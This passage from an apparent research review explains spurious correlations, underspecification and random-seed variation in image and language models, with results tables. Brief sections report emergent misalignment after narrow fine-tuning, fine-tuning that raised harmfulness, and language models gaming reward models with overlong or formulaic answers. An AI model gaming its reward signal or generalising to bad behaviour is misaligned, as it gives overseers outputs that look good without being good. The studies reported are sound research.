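| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 73% (3,498 images) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 22% (1,057) |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 4% (184) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1% (56) |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 44% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 14% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1% (1,387) |

The two cues differ in strength. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, only about a quarter of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. Gender can still mislead a model about men, because only about 2% of them are blond.

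### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With standard training, the network fitted nearly every training image, including those in the smallest groups. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where guessing between the two labels would average 50%.

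They then replaced the average loss with the loss on whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise the maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss on g.

This method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), helped little by itself. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the new objective has almost nothing to improve. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers kept the network from memorising the rare images, either by penalising large weights at least 1,000 times as strongly as usual or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

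| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The penalty and early stopping made standard training worse, because a network that cannot fit every example keeps its average loss lowest by fitting the rarest group poorly. Group DRO prevents this, and its average accuracy stayed within three points of standard training under the same settings.

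Early stopping had a similar effect on the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on this task from 66.0% to 77.7%.

### Larger models under reweighted training

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues asked whether making a model larger has the same harmful effect as letting it memorise. They used a simpler remedy called reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. In Waterbirds, this makes one waterbird on land count as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

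For CelebA they trained a ten-layer network and varied its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width grew, average error fell, but worst-group error rose to over 60% in networks that fitted all the training data. For Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations. Among models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. In both datasets the large models had their highest test error on the smallest group, although they classified every training example in it correctly.

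Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, at more than 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, so small models were also affected by the shortcut. Reweighting reduced the error in small models, but this benefit disappeared in larger ones.

To find out which properties of the data matter, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with 100 core inputs and 100 spurious inputs. Each core input was the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100. Each spurious input was a cue that agreed with the label in 90% of examples, plus noise with variance 1. Averaging the core inputs gives the right label about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the cue. This is a structural conflict under the ordinary average loss. Reweighting removes the conflict because the cue is unrelated to the label once all groups count equally.

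The simulation reproduced the pattern in the image data. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did best when the spurious inputs were replaced with pure noise, or when the majority and minority groups were equal in size. With a 90% majority, small models did better only if the spurious inputs were at least as informative as the core inputs.

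### Discarding majority examples

Prompted by these results, Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest, then trained on what remained with the ordinary loss. For CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. On Waterbirds and the simulated data, models trained after discarding examples also matched or beat the best reweighted models, and larger models now did better than smaller ones on both measures.

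This fits the least-norm argument, in which reweighting leaves the solution unchanged but removing majority examples reduces the norm needed to use the core feature. It also suggests that more data doesn't always help. Adding about 157,000 CelebA photographs in the original proportions quadrupled a large network's worst-group error, even though reweighting had balanced the groups in the loss.

### Last-layer retraining

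A network that fails on minority groups may still have learned the core feature. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that weights them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images of the birds against plain grey. A network trained on balanced backgrounds did only slightly better on the grey images, at 94.7%.

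ResNet-50 may have gained this knowledge of birds from ImageNet, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. They used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, a new linear classifier trained on the network's features could classify the lower image almost as accurately as a network trained without the digit. When the digit always matched the label, as in all of Shah and colleagues' tests, the new classifier still worked if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it worked much less well for cars and trucks. A network can therefore show extreme simplicity bias in its predictions and still have learned usable core features.

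Kirichenko and colleagues based a remedy on this observation. They kept the trained network but fitted a new last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

Later work found some improvement even when the retraining data were not balanced by group, which suggested that fresh examples might be enough. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found a large improvement over standard training when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but none when the balance was the same. The experiments did not support the paper's initial hypothesis that the network compresses its features for training images but not for new ones, so that a last layer fitted on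 new images is less biased. Methods that appear to work without group labels also shift the group balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

### Class balance and model size

Developers often know the labels but not the groups, so they can balance only the classes, for example by using as many blond as non-blond people, whatever their gender. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared ways of doing this on pretrained networks. On CelebA, they tried showing the smaller class more often and giving it more weight in the loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy fell during long training until it was no better than without balancing, probably because the network memorised the few blond men it saw repeatedly.

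Discarding examples from the larger class worked on CelebA because it shrinks the non-blond class but keeps all the blond men. It did harm on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowers their share of the training data from 3.8% to about 2.5%. Discarding only some of the larger class and then showing the smaller one more often gave the best result on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%.

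LaBonte and colleagues then varied model size from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all the training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept improving well beyond the size at which a model first fits all the training data. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew.

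This qualifies the 2020 result, in which larger models lost the benefit of reweighting. Those experiments varied the width of a small network or the number of random features, while LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned whole pretrained networks of different sizes. The effect of size therefore depends on how the developer balances the data and on the type of model, including the type of pretrained network. With ResNets on CelebA, for example, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy but did not change how that accuracy varied with model size.

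### Learning rate

The size of each training step, called the learning rate, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports tests on stacked images in which the digit matched the photograph in 90% of the training data. Depending on the learning rate, an 18-layer ResNet correctly classified between 26% and 48% of the photographs when the digit was no longer informative, and larger rates generally gave higher accuracy. On coloured digits, the effect of the learning rate grew with model size, from about 3 points for a simple network to 31 for ResNet-50.

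The proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make the network's outputs more extreme. Suppose a network follows the cue, giving majority examples a margin of +1 and minority examples a margin of −1. The logistic loss is then 0.31 for a majority example and 1.31 for a minority one. If minority examples make up 10% of the data, they contribute about a third of the total loss. If the outputs become five times as large, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the minority contributes about 99% of the total. Large steps would therefore have an effect similar to reweighting, without anyone needing to know which examples belong to which group. In support of this, networks were more accurate on the test data if minority examples had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

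A large learning rate helped much less on CelebA. Across the learning rates tried, the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%, so even the best result was below chance. A large learning rate is an easy first step, but its results on CelebA were far worse than those from balanced data.

### Planted cues in language-model post-training

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues in the data for post-training, the further training of a language model to answer correctly and follow instructions. They compared three methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) train it to favour good answers over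 rejected ones.

Some cues were irrelevant features of the good answers, such as a date or the word "the". Others restricted the training data, for instance to arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 1 and 5. The researchers built nine datasets, each with the cue in either 10% or 90% of the examples, and trained 162 models. The table shows accuracy on a broader range of questions for seven of the datasets, averaged over the three models.

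| Cue in the training data | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: good answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions on a text: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
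| Questions on a text: answer always in the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a text: good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: tiny required vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Accuracy on the other two datasets, which both involve following instructions, was close to zero in most cases, so those results are not very informative. Irrelevant words and dates made hardly any difference. The largest loss came from data in which the good answer was almost always "no answer", since a model can fit such data by declining every question. Larger size did not help under SFT, where the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%.

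The models may have learned the word and date cues even though these had little effect on accuracy. Shuieh and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not accuracy on questions where the cue points to a wrong answer, and a model that adds a needless date can still be right. They also had no training set without the cue for comparison. The differences between methods are hard to interpret because SFT made three passes through the data, with larger steps, while DPO and KTO made one.

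### From planted cues to natural data

Experiments with planted cues show that networks use a cue of a given strength when it is available. The experimenter chooses whether the cue is present and how strong it is, so these experiments cannot show how common or how strong such cues are in natural data. Natural photographs may also contain many cues at once, some of them unrecorded. Sagawa and colleagues point out that groups in real data can differ in more than the cue, for example in how many labels are wrong. CelebA is closer to natural data, but researchers can study its gender cue only because the dataset records gender.

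The scores also depend on details of training. A pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% in the 2019 experiments and 74.9% in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which most studies leave uncorrected so that their results remain comparable.

The work on large learning rates estimated how much each pixel influenced a network's prediction, in order to connect planted cues with natural ones. On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on background and texture. This suggests that ordinary benchmarks contain similar shortcuts, although the evidence is indirect.

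### Remedies that need group labels

Most remedies with high worst-group accuracy require someone to identify the cue and record it for at least some examples. The next table shows where each method uses these group labels. Validation data are held-out examples that developers use to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. The accuracies come from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, except for those in the last row.

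| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice (retrains with more weight on likely minority examples) | No | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |
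| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Yes | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Selecting 10% of the data by training loss | No | No | 91.9% | Not tested |

The method in the last row comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. It first trains a network with extra weight on the examples the network already fits well, which makes the network rely even more on the shortcut. The method then selects the examples that still have a high loss, which are probably minority examples. It fills the remaining places with majority examples, using a second network to judge how difficult their core features are. The result in the table comes from standard training on this selection.

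This procedure needs no group labels because it relies on the network learning the spurious feature first. If the core feature were easier to learn, the procedure would select the wrong examples. Two older methods without group labels, EIIL and GEORGE, reach only 77.2% and 76.2% on Waterbirds in the same paper's comparison.

Developers without group labels also need a way to choose among methods and settings. LaBonte and colleagues tried choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels. On Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset of online comments, this led to the same choice of class-balancing method as using worst-group accuracy.

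## Experiments that train the same model many times

Experimenters who plant a cue have to choose it in advance. They can also find out what an objective leaves open by training the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines details such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the trained networks have the same held-out accuracy but behave differently on some other test, that behaviour was settled by the arbitrary choice of seed rather than by the data and the objective.

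Training the same model many times also helps to distinguish underspecification from structural conflict, because structural conflict should make all well-trained networks fail in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for differences between runs as well as a drop in accuracy.

### Stress tests and three checks

A stress test measures behaviour that ordinary held-out accuracy does not cover. In some tests, D'Amour and colleagues computed accuracy separately for subgroups of the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. In others, they used data from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera, or distorted the original images. In contrastive tests, they replaced one detail of an input, such as "man" with "woman", and measured how the output changed.

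Runs can also differ by chance, especially on a small test set, so the researchers made three checks. They compared the variation in stress-test results with the variation in held-out accuracy, or with the differences between published models. Where they had enough runs, they checked whether held-out accuracy predicted the stress-test result. If it did, the runs were not equally good, and a developer could pick the best one by its held-out accuracy. Finally, they looked for systematic differences in how the runs process the unusual inputs.

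### Fifty runs of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned a larger network, Big Transfer, 30 times, each time starting from the same version, which its developers had pretrained on 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

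| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | Big Transfer, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance alone can't explain this spread, because if every network had the same 19.7% chance of classifying each of the 50,000 test images correctly, the standard deviation would be about 0.18 points. Held-out accuracy also didn't predict which runs were most accurate on distorted images, since every correlation was statistically compatible with zero.

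The ObjectNet results are less striking, because accuracy varied only slightly between runs, though more than chance would produce. For Big Transfer, held-out accuracy also partly predicted ObjectNet accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.47). But runs with similar accuracy still classified many photographs differently. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same classes. For Big Transfer the figures were 25% and 9%.

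Big Transfer was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs varied more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. The Big Transfer runs also shared their pretraining, so the experiment could not show what a different pretraining run would have changed. Model size and the amount of data increased together, so it is impossible to say which raised the accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues also derived a version of this result for networks with a random, fixed hidden layer, the type that Bombari and Mondelli analyse. Two such networks with different random layers have nearly the same held-out error, but some small shift of the inputs roughly triples the error of one and leaves the other's almost unchanged.

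### Medical models and small samples

The evidence from medicine is more mixed, mainly because the test sets are smaller. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning, and their accuracy varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test found that sample size was unlikely to account for the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

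Ten models that classified skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall, but some of those groups were small. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much variation to expect by chance. On the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark skin, the p-values were 0.29 for type II, 0.54 for type III, 0.03 for type IV and 0.42 for type V. Only the type IV result is below 0.05, and four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low by luck. The researchers call these results exploratory.

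In a third experiment, researchers trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. The timing and combination of tests in these records reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the models differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. A model trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out data, so the models did not need this cue to be accurate.

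The largest sample came from genetics. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. Which one they keep hardly affects accuracy in the population they study. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The scores performed similarly on British participants in a large health database, but varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two populations was 0.135, so a score's rank in one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in its rank in the other. The standard method of choosing variants was slightly better than choosing at random for the British participants and no better for the others.

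### Gender stereotypes in language models

For text, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, they took the similarity between "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" and subtracted the similarity between the doctor sentence and "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

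This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them matched human similarity ratings about equally well. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the model type. More accurate models were hardly more stereotyped, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08 on the two tasks, so high accuracy did not require strong reliance on gender.

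Models with the same pretraining tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns, so part of the difference already existed before fine-tuning. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned the five versions to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy stayed within about one point on ordinary test pairs but varied much more on pairs designed to defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. Held-out accuracy poorly predicted performance on most of these tests. The exception was misspelled words, where rank correlations were about 0.4, so choosing the run with the highest held-out accuracy would help somewhat.

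### Repeated runs of larger models

Few researchers can afford to train a large model many times. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compares three seeds and notes that such comparisons are rare even for fine-tuning.

The clearest recent example comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, using 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. Across six random seeds, the share of words the model got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. It varied by 8.57 points on Common Voice, which has a more varied collection of speakers, and the seed with the best audiobook score did worst there. For a version with 8 billion parameters, trained with three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Every run started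 from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when dropout was turned off.

The seed also affected how much the model's errors differed between groups of speakers. In nine runs that combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, while compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gaps for gender and age. Increasing the clean audiobook data from 100 to 460 hours increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Adding another 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced this variation on most measures but did not remove it. Ginjala and colleagues could not establish whether the variety or the quantity of the added recordings caused the reduction.

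Pretraining seems more stable by some measures. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds apart from two unusual runs, but agreement between runs on individual questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender-bias scores varied widely, though van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects small or poorly designed benchmarks. The same doubt applies to the BERT results. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other, so fine-tuning noise alone is unlikely to explain those results, but this doesn't show that a few sentence templates measure gender bias in general.

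Larger models may also vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to each next word or word fragment. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more alike again after diverging earlier, while runs of the smaller ones never did. The runs agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. This fits the idea that training data constrain a model's behaviour most where examples are plentiful.

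Random seeds also affect emergent misalignment, which has been studied in much larger models. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Only two showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds, so a single run could easily give the wrong impression of a model.

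### Shortcuts that every run shares

Training the same model repeatedly reveals only what varies between runs. Across 50 runs, ResNet-50 lost an average of 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even an unusually good run would classify only about a quarter of the images correctly, so most of the loss was common to all the runs. The images still contained usable information, since Big Transfer classified more than half of them correctly.

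A failure that all runs share can come from structural conflict or from a strong inductive bias. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give a clear example of the second in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They used collages from earlier work, which resemble the stacked images of Shah and colleagues but combine four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the pictures was enough to determine the label. Ordinary training produced networks that were 99.8% accurate when only the handwritten digit was informative and no better than chance when only one of the other pictures was. Such networks retrained with new seeds would agree closely, even though the objective left four possible rules open.

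Shared errors also limit what developers can gain by combining runs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's responses. For each task and model size, up to 3 billion parameters, they trained 25 reward models using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The 25 had similar held-out accuracy. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choice much lower, and this gap did not disappear in larger models. Training a language model further to raise its score from one reward model increased the disagreement, because the language model produced responses unlike those in the original data.

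An ensemble of five reward models gave better results than a single one, particularly when the members' pretraining seeds differed. An ensemble helps when one member overrates a bad response and the others don't. But all members shared some errors, so language models trained against the ensembles still learned to write overlong summaries when the goal was quality, overly short ones when the goal was factual accuracy, and formulaic answers when the goal was helpfulness.

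Retraining a model can also change the explanations of its decisions. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. Explanations of equally accurate networks' predictions often conflicted over which facts about a person had influenced the result. Combining networks into ensembles made the explanations more consistent, but consistency alone can't show that the model relies on the right features.

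Sometimes the seed changes the size of a failure and the training data determine its direction. The 2025 study *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fine-tuned each of its models five times on each dataset, and harmfulness rose in every case. In the most variable case, the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending only on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues say their method underestimates the problem, because developers also make arbitrary choices about optimisers, batch sizes and much else. Varying more of these choices may reveal more alternatives, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss. Such alternatives may not exist, or the search may have been too narrow to find them.

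### Training models to differ

Instead of relying on the seed, Teney and colleagues trained several models together and penalised them for using the same features. The gradient of a model's output with respect to its input shows which small changes to an image would affect the prediction most. For each pair of models f₁ and f₂, they added the penalty

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

which is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. A small change that strongly affects one model then has little effect on the other.

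An image has so many pixels that models can satisfy this condition in useless ways, for example by relying on different isolated pixels. With the penalty alone, the best of 1,024 models on each of the four collage tests averaged only 71.9% accuracy. Teney and colleagues therefore used unlabelled examples to learn which changes are typical of natural images, and added a second penalty that favours those changes. Training only eight models with both penalties, then fine-tuning and combining the best ones, raised the average to 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly on the test conditions.

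The method's unlabelled examples included the test collages, in which the four pictures no longer match, and the researchers used labelled test data to choose the best models. Without data that break the pattern, a developer would have several equally accurate models and no way to tell which to use.

The same problem arose in detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from hospitals absent from training. Teney and colleagues kept an existing network's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier. Ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy at the test hospitals, with almost no variation between seeds. Training 12 deliberately different classifiers and combining the best raised this to 82.5%, so the network had already learned useful features that the usual classifier did not use. Accuracy at the training hospitals did not identify the better classifiers, but fewer than 1,000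 labelled images from the test hospitals would have been enough to do so.

### Adding medical knowledge

A developer who knows how a model should behave can build that requirement into training. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using sets of decision trees to predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Models trained in the usual way, on about 68,000 of the 85,432 patients in the data, sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced tumour with everything else equal.

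The researchers asked five clinicians which features should always lower the chance of survival as they increase. They settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and the level of a protein called PSA in the blood, and required the model to respect these relationships. With and without the constraints, the models scored 0.77 on a measure of how well they rank patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The constraints removed the implausible predictions without reducing accuracy, as D'Amour and colleagues would expect in an underspecified problem. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge did reduce performance, so not every possible constraint fitted the data equally well.

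Vallon and colleagues also drew 300 training samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, and trained a constrained and an unconstrained model on each sample. The constraints improved accuracy only in the smallest samples. As the samples grew, the two models' predictions moved closer together, but the difference levelled off above zero, so the constraints still affected predictions even with 8,000 patients from the same source.

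In another experiment, six clinicians compared explanations from the two kinds of model for 216 patients. They were more likely to prefer the constrained model when the explanations differed more. However, all the accuracy tests used patients from the same database who were diagnosed in the same two years. These tests show that the constrained model can perform well on such patients, but not whether it would predict better for patients elsewhere.

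## Tests of trained image classifiers, in the laboratory and in hospitals

Experiments with planted cues and repeated runs require control over training, but most classifiers in use were already trained on data not collected for such experiments. Researchers can still edit the images they give a trained network, or look for images in which a suspected pattern fails. Both methods can show that the network relies on a particular cue. The reason is harder to establish, since the network may have learned the cue by chance or because using it improved accuracy on data from the training source.

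### The cue-conflict test

A cat's characteristic outline and fur nearly always appear together in photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. All four networks tested had classified the source pictures correctly.

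Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, chose it in 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

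A network can do well on ImageNet using small details alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could combine information only within windows of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The right class was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the class that matched the shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted. The repainted dataset was no larger than the original, so this preference for shape came from breaking the link between texture and label.

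A network trained on both the repainted and original images was almost as accurate on ordinary photographs (74.6%, down from 76.1%) and more robust to most kinds of distortion. A network can therefore classify photographs accurately without learning the usual solution.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict test:

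- The textures also contain colours and small shapes. The texture for "bottle", for instance, is a picture of many bottles.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from every position, so the texture has an advantage over the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

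They also argue that the test measures the wrong thing, because when cues conflict, the one that determines the network's answer may only be the more conspicuous, and the network may depend heavily on the other in ordinary photographs. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced the texture. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted its global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs, and this time the people chose from a list of written names.

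The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
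| EfficientNet, a convolutional network | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |

Shuffling the pieces of each image made the standard ResNet-50 lose 72% of its accuracy. Each piece keeps its surface pattern, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network had relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and similar accuracy on the unaltered photographs (95% and 93%), but they respond very differently to shuffling. Underspecification predicts this pattern. However, the newer training may include images altered in similar ways, such as by blanking out a patch, so some of the gain could come from training on damaged images. Newer training also doesn't guarantee the improvement, as EfficientNet's 24% shows.

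### Replies to the suppression test

The suppression test compares two kinds of damage that may not be equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid leaves about 18% of the shape signal. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could therefore mean that the network relies more on shape, or just that shuffling removes more of what identifies the object.

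Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is then

1 − J(altered images)/J(original images).

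For example, if J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They blurred images to remove texture and applied a rubber-like warping to disrupt shape, both at many strengths. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

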